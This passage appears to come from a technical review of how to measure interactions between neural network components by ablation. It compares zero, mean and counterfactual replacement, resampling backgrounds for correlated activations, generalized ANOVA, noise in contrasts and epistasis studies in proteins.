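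Makou and colleagues found a case where the conclusion seemed to depend on the replacement value. They searched for copying circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using prompts from four bands of token frequency and a mixed control. Some connections between components appeared in the circuits for only one of the five conditions. To test whether these connections were specialized, they added them to those shared by all five conditions and measured how much accuracy rose.

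With paired-counterfactual replacement, accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 more in the condition where the connections had appeared than in the others, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. With zeros, the advantage was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. With means, it was not significant in any model. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the replacement method and not from specialization.

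The evidence for this is mixed. In the three largest models, zero replacement left accuracy so low that adding the connections raised it by at most 0.004, which left almost no room for an advantage. With means, the estimated advantage in the same models was 0.048 to 0.069, larger than the 0.016 to 0.028 under counterfactual replacement. It was also larger relative to its spread, with a Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) of 0.39 to 0.56, compared with 0.16 to 0.26. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that the advantage disappears with means. The clearest support comes from Pythia-160M, where the added connections still raised accuracy by 0.127 with zeros, and by the same amount in the other conditions.

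Makou and colleagues report only total effects, but an interaction can be inferred from their numbers. In Pythia-410M, with counterfactual replacement, the condition-specific connections achieve 0% accuracy alone but add 0.45 when the shared connections are intact. Accuracy should also be about zero when the prompt is fully corrupted, because the model then has essentially no way to find the answer, so the interaction contrast between the two groups is about +0.45. With zero replacement, accuracy stays near zero even when both groups are intact, so the contrast is near zero. This does not show that the two groups work independently, because the model has stopped working and its accuracy would be near zero whether or not they interact.

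#### The number of replaced components

The replacement value seems to matter more when an experiment replaces more of the network. *Circuit Condensation* tests a circuit by replacing every connection outside it. It found circuits using paired counterfactuals, then retested some of them using means, on a task about Python docstrings. The circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B then scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that withstood a change of replacement value generally kept most of the network's connections.

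Nur'aini and colleagues saw a similar difference between two tests of the same heads. In Llama-3.2-3B they selected about 52 of 672 heads as important for sentiment. When they replaced these heads with their means, the model lost 54% of its accuracy on Indonesian, compared with 4% when they replaced random heads outside the selected set. Replacing the selected heads with zeros also did the most damage on average. The opposite test, which keeps the selected heads and ablates the other 620, gave more variable results with zeros.

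In a study of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each of the four runs for a pair replaces at most two heads if the reference is the intact network, but at least 142 if it is the ablated network. Interactions measured from the ablated reference are therefore likely to depend more on the replacement value than those measured from the intact reference.

### Learning the replacement value from the dividends

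Ren and colleagues learn replacement values that make the dividends sparse, meaning that few of them differ from zero. The function f = (x₁ − 4) × (x₂ − 1) shows why this might help. At the targets (3, 2), zero replacement gives four nonzero terms: a constant of 4, single terms of −3 and −8, and a pair term of 6. With replacement values of 4 and 1, the only nonzero term is the pair term, which is −1. Setting either component to its replacement value removes the effect of the other, so these values are a reasonable definition of "off" for this function.

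Sparsity cannot be the only requirement for choosing replacement values. On a single prompt, replacing every activation with its own value gives the sparsest result, since every term except the constant is then zero, but it ablates nothing. Fitting one set of values to many prompts rules this out, but a replacement can still hide an interaction on some of those prompts. For f = x₁² × x₂ with x₁ = 3, replacing x₁ with −3 makes the pair term zero because 3 and −3 have the same square.

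Choosing replacement values to make interactions rare also risks circular reasoning, because a small number of interactions is then partly a result of the choice. The result would be more convincing if interactions were also rare with values chosen in another way, or if the learned values correctly predicted the effects of new combinations of ablations.

### Is zero complete removal or an arbitrary state?

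One reason to choose zero is that it removes everything a component contributes. A head's average output may be part of its function, for example if later layers rely on a constant vector that the head writes, and mean replacement leaves that vector in place. Zero also requires no data, so researchers don't have to choose which prompts to average over. For engineering purposes, it directly measures the effect of deleting the head. Makou and colleagues call zero the stricter intervention.

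Li and Subramani object that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for an activation. We can make this objection precise by changing a network without changing its output. If we return to f = x₁ × x₂, add 5 to the first component's activation on every prompt, and subtract 5 before the multiplication, the pair term from zero rises from 6 to 16, because the first target is now 8. The pair term from the mean is still 2, because the mean also rises by 5.

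GPT-2 has constants of this kind. Each head's value bias, a learned vector, adds the same amount to the head's output at every position, so it could be moved into the bias of the whole attention layer without changing any prediction. Zeroing the head would then leave the constant in place, whereas in the original network it removes it. What counts as the head's contribution therefore depends partly on how the programmer divides the layer into parts.

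Replacing activations with zero can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Later layers were trained with each head's average output present, so removing many averages at once may break functions unrelated to the task. The near-zero accuracy of the larger Pythia models under zero replacement is consistent with this. Mean activations can be unrealistic too. If x₁ is always −1 or 3, its mean of 1 never occurs, although it is the constant with the smallest average squared distance to the real values. Each resampled activation occurred on some prompt, but several together may form a combination that no prompt produces.

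*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses both kinds of replacement because they test different claims. The prompts for Pythia-410M contain 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and the paper measures how much switching between these mixes changes the model's preference between two answers. Setting the outputs of selected heads to zero tests whether that difference disappears. Replacing them with their means from the opposite condition tests whether the answer moves by the expected amount.

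Zeroing heads can remove the difference merely by disrupting the model. Using the opposite mean instead helps rule this out. For three of the four symbol orders, between one and about seven heads were enough to score above 0.8 on both tests, where 1 is perfect. When all the Cs came first, even 12 heads scored only 0.66 for removing the difference and 0.76 for reproducing it. Li and colleagues ablated or replaced each set of heads together, so the scores include interactions within the set but do not measure their size.

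## Choosing a background when components are correlated

The standard ANOVA decomposition requires independent components. An experimenter can guarantee this by deciding separately whether to ablate each one, but activations recorded from real prompts are rarely independent. Two heads in the same run process the same text, and a later head also receives the output of earlier ones, so their activations tend to vary together. Resampling activations either breaks these correlations or keeps them, and an interaction that is large under one choice can be zero under the other.

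### Two components that always match

Suppose two components have activations x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activations are always equal because both components detect the same feature of the prompt. The output is x₁ × x₂, which is 1 on every real prompt, so there is no variance to explain.

When each activation comes from a separate random prompt, all four combinations are equally likely. The output is 1 when the activations match and −1 when they don't, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Fixing either activation leaves the average at 0, so neither component has an effect of its own and the pair interaction accounts for all the variance.

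The generalized covariance K of MacLeod and colleagues compares the two backgrounds directly. The average output is 1 when the activations are drawn together and 0 when they are drawn separately, so K = 1. Their generalized Wick interaction on a real prompt is 1 − 0 − 0 + 2 × 0 − 1 = 0.

Real activations usually fall between these extremes. If x₁ and x₂ have correlation r, the output has variance 1 − r². At r = 0.9, the activations differ on 5% of prompts and the variance is 0.19. All of this variance is still attributed to the pair, because knowing only one activation doesn't change the expected output.

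The source of the correlation matters too. Suppose component 2 copies component 1. If we resample component 1 and let component 2 run as usual, component 2 copies the new value and the output stays at 1. Only resampling component 2 can break the match. With separate draws, the average output is 1 whenever component 2 is intact and 0 otherwise, so the decomposition assigns the whole effect to component 2 and the interaction is zero. The recorded activations are identical in the two networks, so we cannot tell from their correlation which result to expect.

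### Four ways to fill in what was removed

In the original network, where both components read the prompt directly, the output of 1 splits differently depending on how we choose the activations of removed components. These are the terms on a prompt where both activations are +1:

| Background | Constant | Each single term | Pair term | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate prompt for each component | 0 | 0 | **+1** | the natural correlations |
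| One other prompt for all removed components | 1 | −1 | **+2** | independence, orthogonality |
| Average conditional on the kept components | 1 | 0 | **0** | independence, orthogonality, the reading as an intervention |
| Generalized ANOVA | 1 | 0 | **0** | independence, full orthogonality, the simple formula, the reading as an intervention |

#### Separate prompts or a shared one

Drawing each component's value separately keeps the explicit formula and the uncorrelated terms, and an experimenter can carry out the runs needed for each average. But half of the draws in the example produce a state that no prompt produces. With ten two-valued components that always match, prompts would produce only 2 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations.

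A shared draw replaces all the removed activations with those from one other prompt. If both components are removed, their replacements match and the output is 1. If only one is removed, its replacement matches the remaining component in half of the draws, so the average output is 0. Möbius inversion of these averages gives the −1 and +2 in the table. The pair term is +2 on every real prompt, so it doesn't average to zero and can't serve as an ANOVA term. The result is an anchored decomposition averaged over real prompts as anchors. The pair term is 0 for the half of the anchors that equal the target and 4 for the rest.

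*Causal scrubbing* tests an explanation of a network by resampling the activations that are unimportant according to the explanation. Its appendix considers three ways to resample four such activations, using one prompt for all four, one for each of two pairs, or a separately drawn prompt for each activation. It treats all three as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Separate draws test the most specific hypothesis because they allow the most swaps.

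By default, the method samples unimportant activations jointly if they feed the same later component. Sampling them all independently would make the background depend on how the network is written, because a network can be rewritten as an equivalent one with different parts. The network may also need some of the usual correlations to work at all, though according to the appendix it is uncertain which ones.

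Fixed groups are a compromise. If we always resample the components in a group together and draw each group from its own prompt, the groups are independent and the standard ANOVA formula applies to them. However, grouping hides any interaction between components in the same group. In the example, a group containing both components would have no effect.

MacLeod and colleagues' method can show which correlations affect the average output. Three components can be grouped by prompt in five ways: all separate, all together, or any one of the three pairs together with the third separate. Comparing "X and Y together, Z separate" with "all separate" measures how much the average output changes when X and Y come from the same prompt. The number of groupings rises to 15 for four components and 115,975 for ten, so researchers studying many components have to choose which groupings to test.

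#### Conditional averaging

Conditional averaging fills in the removed activations only with values that occur alongside the kept ones. In the example, if x₁ = 1 is kept, x₂ must also be 1, so no impossible combination arises and the only nonzero term is the constant.

The problem is clearest in a network that outputs x₁ and does not use component 2. On a prompt where both activations are +1, the expected output is 0 if we know neither activation and 1 if we know either or both. The formula gives +1 for component 1, +1 for component 2 and −1 for the pair. Component 2 therefore gets as much credit as component 1, and the two look redundant, even though ablating component 2 would never change the output and component 2 could not replace component 1.

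*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses the "indirect influence" debate, which is about whether an input the model doesn't use should get credit for its correlation with one it does. Such credit can help detect proxies, as in redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. But it is a serious defect in an ablation study, which is meant to measure what the component does.

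Conditional averaging may also fail to remove anything. In the example, the kept x₂ determines the replacement for x₁ and restores exactly the value we meant to remove. Li and Janson distinguish such partial ablation, where the replacement may carry information about the current prompt, from total ablation, where it carries none. Continuous activations also almost never repeat exactly, so conditional averaging requires a model of how they depend on each other, and errors in this model affect the interactions.

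The method also fails to preserve orthogonality. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* that, under their conditions, Möbius inversion of conditional averages gives the correct generalized ANOVA terms only if the inputs are independent.

### Generalized ANOVA

Generalized ANOVA keeps a weaker form of orthogonality, called hierarchical orthogonality. The AB term must be uncorrelated with every function of A alone and every function of B alone, but the A and B terms may be correlated with each other, and so may the AB and AC terms. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables*, Hooker (2007) defined the terms as the set that meets this condition and whose sum best fits the output over the real distribution. Hooker wanted to stop behaviour in very improbable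 regions from dominating the result.

Unlike conditional averaging, this decomposition gives an unused component no credit, provided that x₁ and x₂ sometimes differ. For the product x₁ × x₂ with correlation r, the pair term is x₁ × x₂ − r. At r = 0.9, it is 0.1 on prompts where the activations match and −1.9 on the few where they differ. These numbers measure how the output departs from its average over real prompts, not the average effect of setting the components to particular values.

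Because some terms are correlated, their variances no longer add up to the total. Suppose component 1 writes x₁ and a later component writes −½x₂, partly undoing the first contribution, as Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers in several models. If both activations have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the output's variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, give each term its own variance plus its covariances with other terms:

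- component 1: (1 − 0.4) / 0.45 = 133%
- component 2: (0.25 − 0.4) / 0.45 = −33%

The shares add up to 100%, but one is negative because component 2 reduces the variation that component 1 creates. Il Idrissi and colleagues report the variance and covariance parts separately, which makes such cases easier to recognize.

#### Computing the terms

The simple formula fails because the terms depend on each other. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) derives a coupled system of equations for the terms. For a long time, researchers knew when a solution existed but could not construct one explicitly for general distributions.

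Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give a decomposition for variables with a finite number of values. They build each term from sign patterns divided by the probability of the combination of values, then solve a linear system for the coefficients. Ordinary computers can solve it exactly for up to about 10,000 combinations, which would cover 13 components with two states each. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) extends the construction to continuous variables, but requires the probability density to stay above some fixed minimum throughout a box-shaped range. For larger problems, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes TreeHFD, which estimates the terms from ensembles of decision trees.

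#### When combinations never occur

The matching example violates the assumptions of all the uniqueness results. Chastaing and colleagues require that, however the components are split into two blocks, every combination has at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability it would have if the blocks were independent. Under independence, each mismatch would have a probability of 1/4, but mismatches never happen in this example. Il Idrissi and colleagues exclude any component that is an exact function of others.

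Ferrere and colleagues illustrate the problem with two variables, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. An output equal to x₁ also equals x₂, so crediting either variable reproduces it perfectly and the choice is arbitrary. Their algorithm adds terms for small sets of variables first and skips any term that the existing ones already determine. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for small sets comes from the algorithm, not the data.

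A mushroom dataset has about 10¹⁴ possible combinations of features but only 8,124 observed examples. Single-variable terms reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly on those examples. This is good evidence that the output is additive over them, but not that the classifier would treat new combinations additively. Restricted data do not always look additive, though: on 25,000 poker hands, where the class depends on how the cards combine, single-variable terms explained only 0.3% of the variance.

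### Does behaviour on impossible combinations count?

Suppose the network outputs 1 when the activations match and k when they don't. With separate draws, the pair term on a real prompt is (1 − k)/2, which is +1 if k = −1, zero if k = 1, and −1 if k = 3. The sign and size of the reported interaction therefore depend on k, the network's output in states that never occur on real prompts.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider this kind of dependence a flaw. Shuffling one variable independently of the others makes the model extrapolate, and its errors there distort the importance scores. In a neural network, training may never have constrained k, so the interaction could be an accident. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argue that such evaluations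 give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs.

The opposite argument is that only mismatched states can reveal the mechanism. A network that multiplies x₁ by x₂ and one that always outputs 1 give the same output on real prompts, so we need to measure k to know whether the network multiplies. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, whom *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also cites, recommend interventions for almost all uses because using conditional averages confuses association with causation.

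*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Intervening worked better for explaining to applicants why a model made its prediction, and the changes it identified altered the prediction more effectively. Conditional averages found more of the true features when the goal was to discover relevant genes from RNA data with a sparse model. Ablation studies aim to explain the model, which favours intervening, but a particular intervention may still not engage the network's normal mechanism.

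Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can easily push activations outside their natural range. Suppose real activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough such mixing produces unnatural activations for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes, where the range of each coordinate doesn't depend on the others.

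Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that real inputs don't use. Such a hidden pathway can produce the predicted output, so a successful prediction doesn't prove that the experiment used the same pathway as real inputs. They stress that the harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. In the matching example, mismatched runs are good evidence that the network can multiply, but no evidence that the interaction affects its output on any real prompt.

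An experimenter can measure how unusual the mixed states are. Grant and colleagues compared the distribution of altered activations with that of natural ones, using the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. A large distance is a reason to check whether downstream components behave as they do on real prompts, though it doesn't invalidate an interaction.

### A fixed reference does not avoid the problem

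An anchored decomposition needs no background distribution, so it avoids the choice between separate, shared and conditional draws, but it still uses unnatural states. In the matching example, zero is the mean of each activation. With zero as the anchor, the pair term is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Three of the four runs in this calculation set at least one activation to zero, a value neither activation ever takes.

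Choosing a real state as the anchor doesn't solve this. Both (−1, −1) and (1, 1) occur on real prompts, but measuring the interaction between the two components also requires (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are impossible. The interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and half of it comes from the two impossible states.

*Causal scrubbing* describes how mean ablation can mislead when the mean is an unnatural value. Suppose setting an irrelevant component to its mean happens to make a regression model output larger numbers. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on prompts where the model usually overestimates, and harmful on prompts where it underestimates.

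Even a state that occurred in training can give a misleading result. In another example from *Causal scrubbing*, a network trained with dropout normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but uses M3 instead of M2 when dropout sets M2 to zero. Zeroing M2 therefore does little harm to the output, and M2 seems unimportant. Resampling M2 doesn't trigger the switch to M3, so the output gets much worse, which shows that the network normally depends on M2.

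## Estimating interactions from noisy and incomplete runs

Every calculation so far has used a complete run table without errors. In practice, the entries are estimates, and large tables have missing runs. Errors and missing runs affect the anchored and ANOVA decompositions differently.

### How errors add up

A network with fixed replacement values gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt, so the error in each entry comes from the sample of prompts or resampled activations used to compute its average. Suppose these errors are independent and each has variance s². Variances add when independent quantities are added or subtracted. An anchored contrast of order k combines 2^k entries with weights of +1 or −1, so its variance is 2^k × s².

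The average contrast at p = 1/2 uses all 2^n entries. It is a mean over 2^(n−k) backgrounds, so each entry has a weight of ±1/2^(n−k), and the variance is

2^n × s² / 4^(n−k) = 4^k × s² / 2^n

For three components this gives:

| Contrast | Variance from one anchor | Variance of the average at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| single effect | 2s² | 0.5s² |
| pair | 4s² | 2s² |
| triple | 8s² | 8s² |

The two standard errors are equal for the triple, as are the contrasts themselves. If s were 0.5 in the running example, the A–B contrast of +1 from the ablated reference would have a standard error of 1, so we couldn't distinguish it from zero.

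Averaging is more precise partly because it uses more data. With ten components, an average pair contrast has variance s²/64, compared with 4s² from one anchor, but it takes 1,024 runs instead of four. Repeating each of the four anchored runs 256 times with fresh samples would be just as precise. Averaging is more efficient when we want many interactions, because the same 1,024 runs give the average contrasts of all 45 pairs. Measuring all 45 from one anchor takes 56 different runs. If we divide 1,024 runs equally among those 56, each anchored contrast has 14 times the variance of the average one.

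If every run uses the same prompts, assuming independent errors overstates the standard error of a contrast. Some prompts have a larger logit difference than others regardless of what we ablate, and this shared part of the error cancels in any contrast because a contrast has as many plus signs as minus signs. We should then compute the contrast separately for each prompt and estimate the standard error from its spread across prompts.

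### Predicting joint effects from single ones

Studies often measure only single effects, so it matters how well these predict the other runs. Suppose two components have an interaction contrast of d. An additive model anchored at one of the four states fits three runs exactly and misses the fourth by d, so its mean squared error is d²/4. The additive part of the ANOVA decomposition misses each of the four runs by d/4, so its mean squared error is d²/16, a quarter of the anchored model's.

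Xiaoqun Wang (2008), in *On the Approximation Error in High Dimensional Model Representation*, proved a general version. Suppose we draw both the anchor and the state to be predicted from the background distribution. The expected squared error of the anchored additive model is then

sum over orders l ≥ 2 of (l² − l + 2) × (total variance components of order l)

The ANOVA model's error is the same sum with every weight equal to 1. The anchored weights are 4 for pairs, 8 for triples and 14 for sets of four, so the expected anchored error is at least four times as large.

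The weight on an ANOVA term of order l comes from counting how often the term appears in the anchored model's error. It appears once with all its components at the target, l times with one component at the target and the others at the anchor, and once with all of them at the anchor, multiplied by l − 1. These pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 1 + l + (l − 1)² = l² − l + 2 times the variance of the term.

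In the running example, the pairs have a total variance of 0.1875 and the triple has 0.25, so the expected anchored error is 4 × 0.1875 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.75.

| Additive model | Mean squared error | Relative to the output's variance |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Intact reference | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Ablated reference | 3.50 | 1.81 |
| Average over all eight anchors | 2.75 | 1.42 |

A relative error above 1 is worse than the error from predicting the overall mean for every run. The theorem concerns the average over anchors, and individual anchors vary a lot. In this example, the relative error ranges from 0.26 for the anchor with A and B intact and C ablated to 3.35 for the anchor with only C intact.

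This comparison weights all eight states equally, which favours ANOVA because its additive part is the least-squares fit over those states. The ranking can reverse near the intact network. The intact-reference model is exact when we remove any one head, but the ANOVA model predicts an output of 2.25 when we remove A, and the actual output is still 3.

### The same arithmetic in proteins

The best experimental comparisons come from biochemistry, where researchers mutate several positions in a protein, measure every combination, and test whether the effects are additive. The unmutated protein, or wild type, corresponds to the intact network, and a mutation corresponds to an ablation. Biologists call the interactions epistasis, and they can likewise measure effects relative to the wild type or average them over backgrounds.

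Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, computed both from measurements of how tightly PDZ3, a small protein domain, binds its target. Two of the mutations, H372A and G330T, are in the protein, and the third, T-2F, is in the target. The values are changes in binding energy in kcal/mol, with standard deviations in brackets. A positive single effect means weaker binding.

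| Term | From the wild type | Averaged over backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| T-2F | 2.22 (0.07) | −0.41 (0.06) |
| T-2F and G330T | −2.33 (0.16) | −1.50 (0.12) |
| T-2F and H372A | −3.76 (0.18) | −2.92 (0.12) |
| all three | 1.67 (0.25) | 1.67 (0.25) |

T-2F weakens binding by 2.2 in the wild type, but strengthens it by 1.5 when H372A is present and by 2.2 when both other mutations are present. Its average effect is small only because large opposing effects nearly cancel. The measurement errors follow the noise formulas. For pairwise interactions, the error is about 1.4 times as large when measured from the wild type as when averaged over backgrounds, close to the predicted √2. For the three-way interaction, the error is the same either way.

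A second dataset covers four mutations in Shaker, a potassium channel. When effects are measured from the wild type, the average size of the terms rises with their order, from 6.9 for single mutations to 19.1 for all four. When they are averaged over backgrounds instead, the single, pair and triple terms shrink to between 1.6 and 2.0, while the four-way term stays at 19.1. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the four-way term dominates and that the positions act as one cooperative unit.

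That conclusion depends on comparing contrasts rather than variance components. In the Shaker data, the four-way term accounts for only 19% of the variance, while single effects account for 52%.

Poelwijk and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over all combinations also has a drawback. Most proteins with many mutations don't work at all, so we learn little about working ones by averaging over them. The same concern applies to a network with half its heads ablated. Poelwijk and colleagues' partial average leaves out combinations with more than a chosen number of mutations. If we allow at most two ablations in the running example, the effect of A is the mean of 0, 3 and 1, or 1.33, instead of the full average of 1.

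### Does a single reference exaggerate interactions?

Biologists disagree about how much high-order interactions matter, and part of the disagreement is about method. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reanalysed 20 protein datasets, including ones on antibodies, enzymes and fluorescent proteins. Each dataset had between 32 and 160,000 possible variants. Their model adds up averaged effects and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling. They fitted each model to some of the variants and tested it on the rest.

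Single effects and the curve explained a median of 91% of the variance. Adding pairs raised this to 96%, with at least 92% in every dataset, and triples added only about two percentage points. Park and colleagues also computed exact terms from the wild type, up to first, second and third order, and used them to predict variants with more mutations. These predictions explained a median of less than 20% of the variance at every order.

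They attribute the difference to the use of a single reference. Anything unusual about the wild type and its close relatives affects every higher-order term. Measurement noise also accumulates, because higher-order terms add and subtract more measurements. In a simulation with five positions and no five-way interactions, a small amount of noise produced large five-way terms.

Without the curve, however, single effects explained a median of only 59% of the variance, and single and pairwise effects together explained 87%. In the most extreme dataset, 99.9% of variants lay at the lower limit of the measurement, and adding the curve raised the variance explained by single effects from 1% to 97%.

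In our running example, we can give A and B a score of 1 each and C a score of 1.5, then add up the scores of the intact heads. The output is 0 for every run with a total of 1.5 or less, 1 for the run with a total of 2, and 3 for every run with a total of 2.5 or more. A steep sigmoid from 0 to 3 can therefore reproduce all eight runs as closely as we like. The contrasts of −3 and +1 are still correct, but one floor and one ceiling acting on three additive effects could produce them all. No rising curve could explain the T-2F data in this way, because the effect of that mutation changes sign.

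#### The objection

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who produced some of the 20 datasets, responded to an earlier version of the paper in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They agree that exact subtraction from a wild type is fragile, but point out that most of the original studies didn't use it. Those studies fitted all the data at once by least squares, coding each position as 0 for the wild type and 1 for a mutation.

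Such a fit makes the same predictions as one in the averaged coding, which uses −1 and +1. To switch codings, we replace each 0/1 variable x with (1 + z)/2, where z is −1 or +1. This keeps all terms at order K or below, so models in both codings can represent the same functions, and least squares gives the same fitted function. In the running example, the additive fits −0.75 + A + B + 2C and 1.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + c are the same function. This holds even with noise and missing runs, as long as both fits use the same runs.

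Dupic and colleagues also argue that high-order interactions can be large and widespread even if they explain little additional variance. They fitted terms up to fifth order to antibody data with 16 positions, and some fifth-order terms reached 0.5.

#### What remains in dispute

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) accept in their reply, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, that the predictions are the same and that one set of terms can be converted into the other, but they still object to three things.

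The first is what a truncated fit estimates. Both sides use the example of an AND gate with two inputs and an output of 0 or 1. When effects are measured from the state with both inputs off, neither input has an effect of its own and the interaction is 1. An additive least-squares fit gives each input an effect of 0.5 and explains 67% of the variance, whichever state serves as the reference. Park and colleagues are right that the fitted values are not the single-reference effects. Similarly, in the PDZ data, a fit with single effects and pairs gives T-2F an effect of 1.80, while the wild-type value is 2.22 and the average is −0.41.

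In an ablation study, converting a truncated fit to the intact reference can therefore give the wrong interaction. In the running example, a fit without the three-way interaction still gives an A–B contrast of −1 after conversion, but the correct value is −3.

The second objection is to the high-order terms themselves. Park and colleagues call it contradictory to say that these terms are large but explain almost no variance, and attribute their size to noise. Both can be true, because at p = 1/2 a fifth-order contrast of 0.5 contributes only (0.5/32)², or about 0.0002, to the variance. Noise is a fair explanation when a fit includes every order, as in Park and colleagues' simulation, because the highest-order term is then estimated from a single background. But the antibody fit has 16 positions, so each fifth-order term is an average over 2,048 backgrounds, which reduces the noise.

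Dupic and colleagues put its standard error at about 0.005. That figure accounts for the 2,048 backgrounds but not for the 32 measurements in each contrast. The formula above accounts for both and gives about 0.03. A term of 0.5 is still far too large to be noise of this kind.

It could still be an effect of the measurement's ceiling, which is the third point in dispute. Dupic and colleagues expect the antibody measurements to add up without any curve, because they are binding energies. The same method gave higher values for a different antibody, so they doubt that these measurements reached a ceiling. Park and colleagues reply that the ceiling can differ between antibodies. About 30% of the variants cluster around the same high value, and none of the 65,536 lies well above it. Adding the curve raises the variance explained by singles and pairs from 87% to 95%. The clustering makes a ceiling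 plausible, but the good fit doesn't prove it, because specific interactions could also hold many variants near one value.

The reply is convincing about what truncated terms mean, but Dupic and colleagues are right about the equivalence of the fits. Park and colleagues' result of below 20% is evidence against extrapolating from exact low-order terms, but not against reporting interactions relative to a reference, which they accept for describing mutations close to the wild type.

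### When most runs are missing

Ordinary least squares needs at least as many runs as coefficients, so estimating all single effects and pairwise interactions among the heads of GPT-2 small takes at least as many runs as computing the anchored terms exactly. The runs must also vary the components separately, because no regression can distinguish the effects of two heads that are always in the same state.

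To use fewer runs, researchers assume that the decomposition is sparse, with few nonzero terms. Lasso builds this assumption into a regression by penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The anchored and ANOVA codings are no longer equivalent under this penalty, because the same function can have a few large coefficients in one and many small ones in the other.

Three functions of ten components show how much sparsity depends on the decomposition. The table gives the number of nonzero terms, including the constant.

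| Output | Ablated reference | Intact reference | ANOVA at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 if all ten are intact, otherwise 0 | **1** | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| OR: 1 if at least one is intact, otherwise 0 | 1,023 | **2** | 1,024 |
| Parity: +1 if an even number are ablated, otherwise −1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | **1** |

From the ablated reference, the AND function has a single nonzero dividend, for the full set. From the intact reference, removing any component loses the whole output, so every larger set needs a correction for counting that loss more than once. The pattern is reversed for OR, because the output is lost only when every component is removed.

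A chain of heads that all depend on each other therefore has few nonzero terms when the reference is the ablated model, and a group of backup heads has few when the reference is the intact model. Real circuits contain both. The running example has four nonzero terms with the ablated reference, six with the intact reference, and eight in the ANOVA decomposition.

In *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis*, Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024) simulated 4,096 DNA sequences with single effects and a few pair interactions, then fitted Lasso models in both codings to the same data. Both predicted new sequences about equally well, but the single-reference models used more terms, including third-order ones that were not in the simulation.

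Faure and colleagues then used measurements of a yeast RNA molecule in which they knew which positions touch each other. The interactions in the averaged models involved touching positions more often than expected by chance, even with little training data, but those in the single-reference models trained on 16% of the data did not. This favours the averaged coding for these molecules. Dupic and colleagues speculate that the single-reference coding suits binding energies better.

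### Sparse recovery from designed runs

If few terms are nonzero, we can also choose runs that make those terms easy to find. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) do this for dividends. They first measure totals over groups of dividends, then work out which dividend each total comes from.

In the running example, if we keep C intact and vary only A and B, the four outputs are 0, 3, 3 and 3. Möbius inversion turns them into 0 for the empty set, 3 for A, 3 for B and −3 for AB. Each of these values is the sum of two dividends, one for a set without C and one for the same set with C. For example, the 3 for A is the dividend of A plus the dividend of AC.

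Repeating the four runs with C ablated removes every dividend whose set contains C. The total for A falls from 3 to 0, as it would if AC had a dividend of 3 and A had none. The total for AB changes from −3 to 1. A single dividend would either have stayed the same or disappeared, so this total must contain more than one. To separate them in a larger problem, the algorithm groups the components differently and subtracts the dividends it has already identified. This can leave only one unknown dividend in a total that had contained several, and finding it helps to solve for others.

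With three components, this takes all eight possible runs. With n components and K nonzero dividends, the number of runs grows in proportion to K × n instead of 2^n. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 nonzero dividends, Kang and colleagues recovered every term from roughly 100,000 of the 10^301 possible combinations. If no interaction involves more than t components, the number of runs grows in proportion to K × t × log n. This version borrows from group testing, which began as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples.

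The guarantees assume that the nonzero dividends are scattered at random among the possible sets. In the first version, a typical interaction would then involve half of all the components, which is implausible for a real network. Kang and colleagues note that real interactions tend to share members, and expect that a more specialized algorithm could exploit this. Their evidence for sparsity comes from three models with about 20 inputs each, where a few thousand of the million or so dividends reproduced the output almost perfectly. The inputs were words, sentences and medical measurements, so the results don't show that dividends of attention heads are sparse.

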